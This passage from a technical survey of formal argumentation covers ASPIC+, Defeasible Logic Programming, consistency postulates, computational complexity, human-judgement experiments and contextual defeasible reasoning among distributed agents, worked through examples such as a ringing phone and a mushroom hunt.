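Dung's theory leaves open how to build arguments and how to find the attacks. ASPIC+ is one of the most widely used systems for doing both. Li and Parsons, in *On argumentation with purely defeasible rules*, set it out. A knowledge base contains axioms, which no argument can attack, and ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. Strict and defeasible rules then combine these into tree-shaped arguments. ASPIC+ adds a third kind of attack to Pollock's rebutting and undercutting, and all three occur in the parcel example:

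- **Undermining** means concluding the opposite of an ordinary premise. Blocked undermines Collect, which assumes that the road is open.
- **Rebutting** works only against the conclusions of defeasible rules. North and South rebut each other, given strict rules that a parcel in one depot is not in the other.
- **Undercutting** relies on names for defeasible rules, so that another argument can refer to them. Log undercuts the step in Blocked from C's report to the state of the road.

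An attack can target any step of an argument, and preferences determine which attacks become defeats. Undercutting attacks always succeed, while undermining and rebutting attacks succeed only if the attacking argument ranks at least as high as the part it attacks. Suppose A ranks D's report above E's. South's attack on North then fails, leaving North with no defeaters. The grounded extension grows to {Log, Collect, North}, and all three undecided arguments are now settled.

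ASPIC+ leaves the choice of ranking to the user. Li and Parsons use a version of the weakest-link principle, which compares arguments by their least reliable rules and premises, so a long argument from good sources can lose because of one doubtful step. They also show that we can turn strict rules and axioms into defeasible rules and ordinary premises, rank these above all the others, and still justify the same conclusions. This should suit agents that want everything to be open to challenge.

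### Defeasible Logic Programming

García and Simari's *Defeasible Logic Programming* presents DeLP, a system that takes one query at a time and explores only the arguments that bear on it, instead of building the whole graph. It can answer YES, NO, UNDECIDED or UNKNOWN.

Consider a Defeasible Logic Programming (DeLP) program used to decide whether Tina flies. It contains the facts that Tina is a chicken and is scared, a strict rule that chickens are birds, and three defeasible rules: birds fly, chickens don't fly, and scared chickens do. DeLP starts with an argument for the query, here that Tina flies because she is a bird. It then looks for defeaters of that argument, defeaters of those defeaters, and so on, building a dialectical tree with the original argument at the root. DeLP marks the tree from the leaves to the root. An argument is defeated if at least one of its direct defeaters is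 undefeated, and undefeated otherwise, so an argument with no defeaters is undefeated. If the root is undefeated, the conclusion is warranted.

DeLP can use specificity to decide which counterarguments count as defeaters, favouring the argument that uses more precise information. The argument from "chicken" beats the argument from "bird" because every chicken is a bird, but not every bird is a chicken. Likewise, the argument from "scared chicken" beats the argument from "chicken". The tree for Tina is therefore a single line of three arguments. Nothing defeats the scared-chicken argument, so the chicken argument is defeated. The original argument from "bird" therefore stands, and the answer is YES.

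DeLP derives these priorities from the rules themselves, whereas in Nute's logic someone has to list them. This partly answers the worry that every unranked newcomer to an open environment has something close to a veto, since a newcomer's vague rule can lose to a more precise one without anyone ranking it. Specificity doesn't settle the conflict between D and E, because neither sighting is more precise than the other, so A still needs some view about which robot to trust.

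DeLP also forbids a line of argument from reusing an argument, which prevents circular disputes. And if a defeater is only as good as its target, the reply to it must be strictly better than the defeater. García and Simari illustrate this second restriction with Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker (Quakers are normally pacifists) and a Republican (Republicans normally aren't). Neither argument beats the other, so the answer on his pacifism is UNDECIDED. The program also says that Nixon lives in Chicago, that people who live there normally have a gun, and that pacifists who live there normally don't. The argument that he has no gun depends on his pacifism. The Republican argument is good enough to defeat it, and DeLP doesn't allow the equally good Quaker argument as a reply, so the answer on the gun is YES. In defeasible logic's terms, DeLP blocks the ambiguity in this case, where grounded semantics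 would propagate it.

### A married bachelor

Each accepted argument can look sound while the conclusions together make no sense. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, show this with a man called John, who wears something that looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. We can imagine that two agents each contribute one of these observations. The rules are:

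- ring ⇒ married
- out late ⇒ bachelor
- married → has a wife
- bachelor → has no wife

The argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other. Nothing attacks the shorter arguments for "married" and "bachelor", because no rule concludes "not married" or "not bachelor". The grounded extension therefore contains both of them. The system concludes that John is both married and a bachelor, but leaves undecided whether he has a wife.

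Caminada and Amgoud found this behaviour in ASPIC, the predecessor of ASPIC+, and in Nute's defeasible logic. They propose three postulates that any rule-based system should satisfy, both for each extension and for its overall conclusions:

- **Direct consistency:** the conclusions never include a statement and its negation.
- **Closure:** if the conclusions include all the premises of a strict rule, they also include what the rule concludes.
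- **Indirect consistency:** applying the strict rules to the conclusions never produces a contradiction.

John's case satisfies direct consistency but violates the other two postulates. As a result, anyone who takes the system's output and applies one of its exceptionless rules will end up in a contradiction. This is likely to happen sooner or later in a group of agents, where one agent's output is often another's premise.

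Other systems detect the conflict in the John example but fail on harder cases. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor's system accepts two tentative conclusions that together contradict an undisputed fact. DeLP detects that conflict but misses one that arises only when four tentative conclusions are combined.

The repair has two parts. The first is to add the transpositions of every strict rule, which are formed by swapping a premise with the conclusion and negating both. From "married → has a wife" we get "has no wife → not married", and from "bachelor → has no wife" we get "has a wife → not a bachelor". The evidence that John is a bachelor now yields an argument that he is not married, and the ring yields an argument that he is not a bachelor. This is sufficient under grounded semantics, and the system accepts the ring and the late nights but leaves his marital status open.

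The first part of the repair isn't sufficient under preferred semantics, because "married" and "bachelor" can still defend each other. The bachelor argument attacks the new argument for "not a bachelor", and the marriage argument attacks the new argument for "not married", so the pair is admissible. The second part of the repair restricts rebutting to conclusions of defeasible rules. "Not a bachelor" comes from a strict rule, so an opponent has to attack the defeasible step behind it, which infers the marriage from the ring. This gives two preferred extensions, one in which John is married with a wife and one in which he is a bachelor without one. With both changes, the ASPIC system satisfies all three postulates under complete, grounded and preferred semantics, provided the strict rules are consistent.

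Caminada and Amgoud warn against going further and adding every strict rule that classical logic allows. Under one such rule, p and not-p together imply not-q, for any q. If two agents disagreed about whether Nixon was a pacifist, their conflicting conclusions could then be combined into an argument against any claim, which brings back the explosion that these methods are meant to avoid.

### How hard are the questions?

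The grounded extension is easy to compute. In each round, the procedure either adds an argument or stops, so there are at most as many rounds as arguments. The other semantics require a search through sets of arguments, and the number of sets doubles with each argument added.

Computer scientists sort such problems by how easily one can check an answer. As Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, explain, a problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short witness that a program can verify quickly. To show that an argument belongs to some preferred extension, it is enough to produce one admissible set that contains it, since every admissible set is part of a preferred extension. For problems in coNP, it is the "no" answers that have such witnesses. The hardest problems in either class, called complete, have no known fast algorithm. Andrews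 and San Mauro (2025), in *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation (Extended Version)*, collect the results for admissible and stable sets, which give the three middle rows here:

| Question about an argument | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | polynomial time |
| Is it in some preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in some stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
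| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The last question, whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension, is harder because even a "no" is difficult to check. A "no" requires a preferred extension that leaves the argument out, and confirming that no larger admissible set contains that extension is a hard search. Defeasible logic, by comparison, draws all its conclusions in linear time.

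These are worst cases, and programs do much better on typical ones. Many translate the question into a formula of propositional logic and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. The most recent international competition for argumentation programs ran in 2025, and *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) announced the final results in February 2026. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) reports that the main track used 322 frameworks of at least 100 arguments each, with a limit of 20 minutes per question. A program's score is its average time in seconds, counting each failure as 2,400 seconds, so lower scores are better.

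ICCMA's *Results and Data* ranks the program mu-toksia first for credulous acceptance, which is the same problem under complete and preferred semantics. It scored 88, ahead of Fudge with 89 and Scallop with 94 (lower is better). For skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, which is harder, mu-toksia scored 127 and reducto 128. Given these scores, mu-toksia failed on at most 11 of the 322 frameworks in the credulous task and at most 17 in the skeptical one. In a separate track that allowed only a minute and did not require guaranteed answers, the best program answered 306 of the skeptical questions correctly.

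The track in which the framework keeps changing between questions is closer to an open environment. Only two programs entered, Scallop and mu-toksia, and Scallop was faster on three of the four tasks. On skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, the two gave different answers in one case, and Scallop's score went from 230 in the preliminary results to 2,349 in the final ones, against 581 for mu-toksia.

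All of this assumes a finite graph, but in ASPIC+ even a finite knowledge base can generate infinitely many arguments. Andrews and San Mauro show that if each argument has only finitely many attackers, questions about admissible sets are much easier than for infinite frameworks in general. No algorithm can always settle these questions, but a program can gather evidence for or against an argument as it runs.

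### Do people judge arguments this way?

The semantics mostly rest on researchers' intuitions about examples, and those intuitions differ. Rahwan and colleagues proposed testing the semantics on people. They began with reinstatement, in which an argument recovers because another argument defeats its attacker. Under all the standard semantics, the reinstated argument should recover fully.

Twenty people approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai rated conclusions on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one of six sets of arguments, argument A was that Mary doesn't limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill. Argument B was that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone use. Argument C was that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. Average confidence in A's conclusion was 5.9 when A was presented alone, 4.0 after B was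 added, and 5.2 after C was added. Participants reinstated A only partly, because C restored about two-thirds of the lost confidence and the remaining gap was statistically significant (p = .007).

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection, even a refuted one, prompts people to think of others. The materials may also be partly responsible. In a separate check with 18 people, C lowered confidence in B's conclusion only from 5.1 to 4.1, close to the midpoint of the scale. This left people unsure whether Mary limits her phone use, and A depends on her not limiting it. Under either explanation, the labels "in" and "out" can't record a partial recovery, which is one reason to consider semantics that give arguments numerical strengths. The researchers also suggest that when a program argues with people, it may be better not to mention an objection at all, even if the program has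 a good answer to it.

Their other experiment tested floating reinstatement, with 47 new participants split between simple and floating problems. In one floating problem, the objection depends on Cody being a bird, and the two replies are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Confidence recovered about as well as in the simple problems, and whether participants preferred one of the two replies made no significant difference. This is modest evidence for preferred semantics over grounded, because a moderate difference between groups this small could easily go undetected. The Cody example is also easy, since it takes little trust in either witness to believe that Cody isn't a bird.

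Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, also found that people's judgements of arguments in plain English matched the formal results in most cases. However, neither experiment could distinguish between many of the rival semantics, because most of them give the same result on simple graphs.

Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, used harder frameworks. They asked 61 undergraduates to imagine themselves on an island with buried treasure, where islanders gave directions and accused one another of being untrustworthy. The fictional setting kept general knowledge out of the answers. The 12 frameworks had three to eight arguments each, for a total of 60. Each participant saw half of the frameworks, both in words and as diagrams. Participants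 marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", discussed it in small groups, and then gave a final individual answer.

One of the six semantics they compared, CF2, handles loops differently from Dung's. It divides the graph into clusters whose members can all reach one another along the arrows. Starting with the clusters that nothing outside attacks, it chooses from each a conflict-free set that can't be enlarged, and deletes whatever those choices attack in later clusters. If three robots form a ring in which each calls the next a liar, preferred semantics accepts none of them, while CF2 returns three positions, each accepting one robot. For two robots that call each other liars, both semantics return two positions, each accepting one robot.

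The percentages below show how often each semantics predicted the final answers. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. "Coherent" participants are those whose answers obeyed basic labelling rules more than 80% of the time.

| Semantics | All 61 participants | 49 coherent participants | 27 coherent participants who departed from grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
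| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |

Across all participants, the other three semantics predicted responses less well than preferred semantics did. Cramer and Guillaume conclude that people used two strategies. Some marked an argument undecided whenever there was any reason for doubt, which grounded semantics predicts well, while others used a more demanding strategy that resembles CF2.

The score for grounded semantics should be discounted somewhat. Grounded semantics labels 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a participant who always ticked "undecided" would have matched it 80% of the time without following any arrows. The instructions also taught participants to mark two arguments undecided when they attack each other. The last column is biased the other way, because it leaves out the people who agreed most with grounded semantics. That selection doesn't affect the comparison between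 CF2 and preferred semantics, and CF2 scores higher in every column. In an earlier study by the same researchers, which used three simpler frameworks about real-world subjects, CF2 also scored higher than preferred semantics, but both scored higher than grounded semantics. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that harder problems lead more people to choose "undecided".

CF2 clearly failed in one framework, which contained a ring of six arguments. There, the more demanding participants' judgements of two arguments matched preferred semantics instead. CF2 also faces a theoretical obstacle to adoption, because ASPIC+ can violate closure when it uses CF2, which means it may accept the premises of a strict rule but not the conclusion. Cramer and Guillaume leave open how to satisfy closure with a semantics that fits people's judgements as well as CF2 does.

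## How do agents with separate rule bases reach a conclusion?

Dung's theory starts from a finished graph of arguments. When every agent keeps its own rules, no agent has that graph, and one agent's argument may need a premise that only another agent can supply. Antonis Bikakis and Grigoris Antoniou developed Contextual Defeasible Logic for this situation. *Defeasible Contextual Reasoning in Ambient Intelligence* (Bikakis, 2009) explains it in detail. The logic is designed for phones, sensors and other small devices that share information over unreliable wireless links, often with no central computer in reach.

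### Should the phone ring?

Bikakis's main example is a mobile phone that belongs to a Dr. Amber. It should ring when a call comes in, unless it is in silent mode or Amber is giving a lecture. Amber has just finished a lecture and is still in the classroom, reading emails, when someone calls. The phone knows that it isn't in silent mode, but it has to ask other devices about the lecture:

- Amber's laptop has a calendar, which lists a class at this hour.
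- A localisation service places Amber in the classroom.
- The classroom manager, a computer installed in the room, reports no class activity. It infers this from the projector, which is off, and from a person detector, which has found only one person in the room.

Each agent has local rules, strict or defeasible, which use only its own literals. It also has mapping rules, which import premises from others. Two of the phone's mapping rules conflict here:

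- class time (laptop), in classroom (localisation service) ⇒ lecture
- no class activity (classroom manager) ⇒ ¬lecture

To settle such conflicts, each agent ranks all the others by preference. The phone ranks the classroom manager first, followed by the localisation service, the laptop and the person detector. This ranking serves the same purpose as the superiority relation in Nute's logic, but it orders sources instead of rules. An argument is only as strong as its least preferred source. The argument for "lecture" depends on the laptop, while the argument against it depends on the classroom manager, which ranks higher. The phone therefore concludes that Amber isn't lecturing, and rings.

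An agent that receives a query about a literal works through these steps:

1. It checks whether its own strict rules prove the literal or its opposite. If so, it replies at once.
2. Otherwise, it finds its rules for the literal and queries other agents about any premises it has to import. Those agents follow the same procedure.
3. It does the same with its rules for the opposite literal.
4. It compares the strongest chain of rules on each side and replies "true", "false" or "undefined".

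Bikakis proved that this procedure always ends. He also proved that, if the rules contain no loops, it gives the same answers as pooling all the agents' rules in one defeasible theory with ambiguity blocking, where the preference orders become a superiority relation.

Loops still cause problems, as they do in Nute's logic. Suppose robot A believes that a bridge is closed because B says so, B relies on C, and C relies on A. Robot D reports from its own knowledge that the bridge is open. Every query includes a list of the literals already under investigation, so the agents detect the loop and stop. If A ranks D above B, it concludes that the bridge is open. If A ranks D last, the circular claim can't establish "closed" but still counts against "open", so A gets "undefined" for both.

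### Four ways to weigh a reply

In the strategy described so far, which Bikakis calls Single Answers, the classroom manager replies only "true". The reply doesn't indicate that this answer depends partly on the person detector, the source the phone ranks last. Bikakis offers three alternatives that send more information.

Under **Strict-Weak Answers**, the sender labels each positive reply strict if it used only its own strict rules, or weak if it needed other rules or other agents. Strict answers take precedence over weak ones, and the preference order is used only to choose between answers of the same type. The laptop and the localisation service give strict answers and the classroom manager gives a weak one, so the phone concludes that Amber is lecturing and stays silent.

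Under **Propagating Mapping Sets**, the sender also lists the sources behind its best chain of rules. The classroom manager now has to list the person detector. This lowers the manager's argument to fourth place, below the laptop, and the phone again stays silent.

Under **Complex Mapping Sets**, the sender lists every chain that leads to its answer and lets the recipient choose. This matters when two agents rank the same sources differently. Bikakis adds another person detector, which the phone prefers to the laptop but the classroom manager ranks last. With Propagating Mapping Sets, the manager reports only the detector it prefers, and the phone stays silent. With Complex Mapping Sets, the manager reports both detectors, and the phone uses the chain through the added one and rings.

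The table compares the four strategies. "Items" counts the truth values and literals in one reply when there are 40 agents.

| Strategy | Phone, one detector | Phone, two detectors | Items per reply | Time, 40 agents | Time, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Answers | rings | rings | 1 | 2.4 s | 16.5 s |
| Strict-Weak Answers | silent | silent | 1 | 3.1 s | 15.6 s |
| Propagating Mapping Sets | silent | silent | 79 | 3.5 s | 27.5 s |
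| Complex Mapping Sets | silent | rings | 2,965 | 207.8 s | out of memory |

The phone ought to ring because the lecture is over. The strategy that uses the least information gets this right, while two that use more get it wrong even with a second detector. This is partly chance, because the phone happens to rank an accurate detector last. But Strict-Weak Answers has a more general problem, which is that it treats an agent's own strict knowledge as fully reliable, even though a calendar entry can be out of date.

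The times come from a deliberately dense test. One agent had as many rules as there were other agents, half for a claim and half against it, and each rule needed premises from nearly all the other agents. Bikakis supplied the replies in advance, so the times include processing but not communication. The computer had a 1.4 GHz Celeron processor and 512 MB of memory, and Complex Mapping Sets ran out of memory in every test with more than 40 agents.

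All four strategies need the same number of messages, which can be large. In one of Bikakis's examples, four agents each have one literal and a mapping rule for every combination of the other three literals. A single query then takes 408 messages, or 30 if the agents store the answers they have already received or worked out.

When rules form a loop, the answer to a query can depend on the queries that led to it. Suppose P follows from Q, Q from R, and R from P, but P also follows from a separate fact. An agent that is asked about Q while P is being investigated will answer "undefined", because the chain leads back to P. If the same query arrives on its own, the agent will answer "true". Bikakis's agents therefore store each answer with the series of queries that led to it. Without loops, they don't need to store the series, and the number of messages is at most proportional to the number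 of agents times the number of literals.

### Asking strangers

A mapping rule in Contextual Defeasible Logic refers to a specific source, so if Amber's laptop leaves the network, the phone's rule about lectures stops working, even if a tablet with the same calendar has just joined. Monte-Alto and colleagues designed a system for open environments that avoids this problem with three additions.

A rule can have an open premise, which any agent may satisfy. The agent evaluating the rule asks every agent present about that premise and ignores those that don't reply in time. New agents can therefore contribute as soon as they arrive, and nobody has to rewrite rules when an agent leaves.

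An open premise also doesn't need an exact match. Each agent has a function that scores the similarity of two literals from 0 to 1, and a threshold above which it accepts one in place of the other. Monte-Alto and colleagues imagine a drone that doesn't know whether it can fly through an open window, and a ground robot that knows one can pass through an open door. If the drone has learned that doors and windows are similar, it can use the ground robot's knowledge. This could go wrong, since windows tend to be smaller than doors. The developer has to supply the similarity scores, as with trust.

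Finally, an agent can send facts along with its query, as robot F did with its observations of the weather. If the recipient has to query another agent, it passes the facts on. Agents can also work on several queries at once without mixing up their facts.

### The mushroom

Monte-Alto and colleagues illustrate all three additions with an example adapted from Bikakis's thesis. Five mushroom hunters in a natural park carry devices, each of which runs an agent. Alice finds a mushroom with a pale brownish cap and a volva, which is a sack around the base of the stem. Her agent has two rules with open premises: she can collect a mushroom if some agent says it is edible, and she can't if some agent says it is not. The other agents have these rules:

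- **Barb:** volva ⇒ ¬edible
- **Charles:** amanita velosa (any agent) ⇒ edible
- **Dennis:** amanita (any agent) ⇒ ¬edible
- **Eric:** volva, pale brownish cap ⇒ springtime amanita

"Springtime amanita" and "amanita velosa" name the same species, but the agents aren't certain of this and give the two terms a similarity of 0.8. Springtime amanitas are one kind of amanita, and the agents give "springtime amanita" and "amanita" a similarity of 0.4. Alice trusts Charles at 0.6, Barb at 0.4 and Dennis at 0.2. Charles and Dennis both trust Eric at 1.

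Alice's agent asks all the other agents whether the mushroom is edible and whether it is not, and sends them the two facts about its appearance. Barb's agent applies its rule to the volva and answers that the mushroom is not edible. Charles's agent can't recognise an amanita velosa, so it asks the others and passes on the facts. Eric's agent replies that the mushroom is a springtime amanita, which is similar enough to an amanita velosa for Charles's agent to answer "edible". Dennis's agent asks about amanitas, receives the same identification from Eric's agent, and answers "not edible".

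Alice's agent now has one argument for collecting the mushroom and two against. The strength of an argument depends on what it takes directly from other agents:

- If it takes nothing from others, its strength is the agent's trust in itself, which is 1 in this example.
- If it takes arguments B₁, …, Bₖ from others, its strength is the average of trust × similarity × strength(Bᵢ). Here, trust means the agent's trust in whoever supplied Bᵢ, and similarity means how well the conclusion of Bᵢ matches the premise.

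Charles's argument takes Eric's identification with trust 1 and similarity 0.8, so its strength is 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Alice's agent takes Charles's answer with trust 0.6. The word "edible" matches exactly, so the similarity is 1 and the result is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The other arguments work the same way:

| Argument | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Collect, because Charles's agent says it is edible | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
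| Don't collect, because Barb's agent says it is not | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Don't collect, because Dennis's agent says it is not | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.08 |

The argument for collecting is stronger than each of the others and defeats both, so the answer is that Alice can collect the mushroom.

The argument for collecting wins only narrowly. If Alice's trust in Charles were t, that argument would have strength 0.8t, which exceeds the opposing argument's 0.40 only when t is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two arguments defeat each other and neither conclusion stands, and below 0.5 the argument against collecting wins. The developer would therefore need good grounds for choosing 0.6 rather than 0.45.

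Eric's identification supports arguments on both sides. Without it, Charles and Dennis would have no arguments, and Barb's would win unopposed. The decision to collect therefore depends on Eric, but the calculation uses only Charles's trust in him, not Alice's. If Charles's trust in Eric were 0.8 instead of 1, the argument for collecting would fall to 0.384 and lose. Monte-Alto and colleagues mention a possible variant that uses only the trust values of the agent that asked the original question.

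The similarity of 0.4 is also questionable, because a single number doesn't show whether two terms probably mean the same thing or one is a kind of the other. Every springtime amanita is an amanita, so Dennis's rule applies fully to this mushroom, and the similarity should arguably be 1. That would raise the strength of his argument only to 0.2, which wouldn't change the outcome here. But if Alice's trust in Dennis were 0.9, his argument would lose at a similarity of 0.4, with a strength of 0.36, and win at a similarity of 1, with a strength of 0.9.

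The formula also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. Alice would lose only part of a meal by leaving an edible mushroom behind, but collecting a poisonous one could kill her. As Bikakis describes it, a small piece of a death cap might get mixed in with edible mushrooms and eaten by accident. An application like this would probably need a larger margin before recommending that she collect a mushroom.

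### Chains, crowds and padding

Multiplying trust values makes an argument weaker each time it passes through another agent who is not fully trusted. If all agents trust each other at 0.6, a report that Alice receives directly has strength 0.6, and the same report through an intermediary has strength 0.36. This seems right for hearsay. A preference order is cruder. *Multi-Agent Systems based on Contextual Defeasible Logic considering Focus* (Monte-Alto, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2020) uses one in an earlier version of the mushroom example. Alice ranks the hunter who plays Charles's part above the one who plays Barb's, so the answer is again "edible", but it would be the same whether her preference were slight or overwhelming.

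As in Nute's logic, the formula's result doesn't depend on how many agents agree. If Alice trusted ten copies of Barb's agent no more than the original, each would produce an argument of strength 0.40 at most, so Alice would still collect the mushroom. But ten independent experts would also count for no more than the most trusted one. Monte-Alto and colleagues suggest adding the strengths on each side as an alternative. In the mushroom example, that would produce a tie, with 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48 on one side and 0.48 on the other.

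Averaging can also make an argument that needs two premises stronger than one that needs only the weaker of them. Suppose Charles's rule also required that the mushroom be growing in the park, and an agent he fully trusts confirmed this. The strength of his argument would rise from 0.8 to (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, and Alice's argument for collecting would rise from 0.48 to 0.54, although the new premise has nothing to do with whether the mushroom is safe. An agent could therefore strengthen its arguments by adding irrelevant premises. Another of the suggested variants, which takes the minimum instead of the average, would prevent this.

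### What openness costs

Agents that don't know whom to ask have to ask everyone, often more than once. In the worst case that Monte-Alto and colleagues analyse, one agent needs n premises, the agent that supplies the first needs all the remaining ones, and so on. Without stored answers, the agents carry out 2ⁿ searches because they work out the later premises repeatedly. Storing answers reduces this to n + 1, so for n = 19 the agents carry out 20 searches instead of 524,288.

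The number of messages is higher because each open premise goes to every other agent. With N agents and stored answers, the total is (N − 1)(n² + n). A run with 20 agents and n = 19 produced the predicted 7,220 messages in 144 milliseconds. The agents store answers by query and literal only, without the series of earlier queries that Bikakis's agents keep. In a system with loops, they may therefore reuse an "undecided" answer where a new search would have found a proof.

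Monte-Alto and colleagues also generated random systems, with 2,000 runs for each setting. The table shows the results for 20 agents, 20 literals and 50 rules. The averages cover only the runs that produced at least one argument.

| Who may supply a premise | Loops | Runs with an argument | Average messages | Most messages | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent | allowed | 727 | 418 | 2,470 | 17.2 ms |
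| Any agent | excluded | 707 | 75 | 1,444 | 2.1 ms |
| A named agent | allowed | 671 | 0.7 | 12 | 0.2 ms |
| A named agent | excluded | 613 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.4 ms |

When loops were allowed, opening every premise to all agents multiplied the average number of messages by about 600. It also raised the average number of arguments found per run from 1.3 to 12.5. The times are short, but Monte-Alto and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how so many messages would affect a real application.

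A later paper compares its system with Contextual Defeasible Logic by rebuilding the dense rules from Bikakis's timing test with 100 agents. The system answered in 722 milliseconds, whereas Complex Mapping Sets had taken 207,828 milliseconds with only 40 agents. The paper concludes that its way of resolving conflicts is efficient. The system probably scales better, because an agent keeps only the strongest argument for each premise instead of every chain. But the two figures are not comparable. The later test ran on a Ryzen 3 processor, more than a decade newer than Bikakis's Celeron. Also, every reply in Bikakis's test came with dozens of alternative chains to weigh, while in the later test the other 99 agents had a single fact each.

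The newer system also sent far more messages than it needed to. It sent 19,404 because there were 99 rules with 98 premises each, and every premise required a query and a reply. Bikakis's agents, which store the replies they receive, would have queried each of the 99 others once, for 198 messages in total. On a slow wireless network, that difference could matter more than processing time.

All these experiments measure the resources agents use to reach conclusions. They can't show whether the conclusions are correct, because the random rules connect meaningless literals and so there is no right answer to compare them with. Whether agents that reason this way would reach true conclusions about mushrooms or any other real subject remains untested.

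### Moderators and repairs

Another option is to let one agent combine the arguments, as in the distributed version of Defeasible Logic Programming designed by Matthias Thimm and colleagues. As Bikakis and Monte-Alto and colleagues describe it, all the agents share the same strict rules, and each has its own defeasible rules. Agents that want to collaborate form an alliance and build partial arguments, which may be missing premises. A moderator, or "meta-agent", then works backwards from the claim and fills in the missing premises in one agent's argument with conclusions from another's.

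Bikakis grants that a central agent makes control and coordination easier. It also spares the other agents from querying one another. However, the membership of an alliance is fixed in advance and an agent can belong to only one, which suits a project team better than strangers who meet in a park. The moderator also joins two partial arguments only if their wording matches exactly. It could not connect Charles's rule about amanita velosa with Eric's "springtime amanita", so Alice would hear only that the mushroom is not edible.

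Some designs fall between using a moderator and having agents query each other directly. *A concurrent language for modelling agents arguing on a shared argumentation space* has agents communicate through a common store of arguments. *Dynamic argumentation in abstract dialogue frameworks* (2011) lets any number of agents build arguments together step by step. It guarantees a sound and complete outcome at its higher degrees of collaboration, which may be a lot to expect from agents that have just met.

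Contextual Defeasible Logic is a kind of multi-context system, in which bridge rules connect separate knowledge bases. Its mapping rules are defeasible bridge rules. According to Monte-Alto and colleagues, most multi-context systems handle conflicts by repair. A version by Minh Dao-Tran and colleagues also has open premises and similarity scores. It searches for every way to match the open premises with agents, then computes the sets of beliefs that the connected system allows. Monte-Alto and colleagues object that, in principle, the search has to start again whenever an agent arrives, leaves or learns something. In their own system, an agent just uses new knowledge the next time a query arrives.

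Unlike repair, resolving conflicts one query at a time doesn't give the agents a single consistent view to act on together. Barb's agent has the same two rules about collecting mushrooms as Alice's agent but its own trust values, so it could tell Barb to leave a mushroom that Alice's agent would let Alice pick.

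## How is the strength of an argument calculated?

In the mushroom example of Monte-Alto and colleagues, Alice's agent compared an argument of strength 0.48 with one of 0.40. Those numbers measured how much trust remained after the information passed from the original observer to Alice, and objections had no effect on them until the final comparison. Other researchers use "strength" to mean a preference, which ranks one argument above another without a number; the credibility of a source, such as Alice's trust of 0.6 in Charles; or a number that a program computes for an argument from everything in the graph that counts for or against it. These meanings are easy to confuse because one often affects another, as when an agent prefers an argument because it trusts the source.

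### Preferences and values

A preference-based framework adds a ranking of the arguments to one of Dung's graphs. An attack fails if its target outranks the attacker. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments* also mentions a version in which each attack has a weight and fails if the weight is below a threshold.

Deleting a failed attack works when two arguments attack each other, because one attack remains, but it can leave an agent with contradictory beliefs when only one argument attacks the other. In the parcel example, Blocked ("the road is blocked") attacks Collect ("the road is open, so A can collect the parcel"), and Collect doesn't attack back. Suppose robot A has no maintenance log and ranks Collect above Blocked, so the attack fails. Deleting it leaves both arguments unattacked, so every standard semantics accepts both, and A believes that the road is both open and blocked.

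We could reverse the failed attack instead, so that Collect attacks Blocked. That gives a sensible answer here, but not for undercutting attacks. If A ranked C's report of a fallen tree above the log entry about C's broken camera, the report would attack the log entry, although a fallen tree is no evidence about a camera. ASPIC+ handles both cases better because it represents the internal structure of arguments. It treats "the road is open" as a separate small argument that rebuts Blocked, and it lets undercutting attacks succeed whatever the ranking. For abstract graphs, *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) notes that every way of using preferences to modify the framework has been criticized.

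The system in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) has the same weakness. It gives each piece of evidence a credibility score, and when two items contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. If their scores are equal, neither attacks the other, so grounded semantics can accept both. In Pollock's approach, the two would defeat each other. This does limited damage because a language model makes the final decision and sees all the evidence along with the scores.

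Value-based frameworks, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, explain where some preferences come from. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Civit and colleagues describe a robot that feeds a patient and must choose a slow or fast pace. Eating quickly carries a small risk of swallowing problems, but eating slowly leaves less time with a visiting niece. A patient who ranks safety above enjoyment will accept the argument for eating slowly, and one who ranks enjoyment higher will accept the argument for eating quickly. The two patients can agree on every argument and attack and still reach different decisions, without either making a mistake.

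### Two formulas

Preferences still leave each argument accepted, rejected or undecided. Gradual semantics give it a number instead. Pollock had computed degrees of justification for beliefs, and Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *Graduality in Argumentation*, brought the idea to Dung's abstract graphs. Most current work uses quantitative bipolar frameworks, which have four parts:

- a set of arguments;
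- a set of attacks between them;
- a set of supports between them;
- a base strength from 0 to 1 for each argument, which is its strength before anything else counts.

DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate") and quadratic energy are two of the most popular semantics for these frameworks. DF-QuAD replaced an earlier method, QuAD, whose results could jump abruptly. According to *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (2018), both QuAD methods lack some desirable properties because their totals saturate, meaning that beyond a certain point further arguments have no effect. Nico Potyka designed quadratic energy to avoid this.

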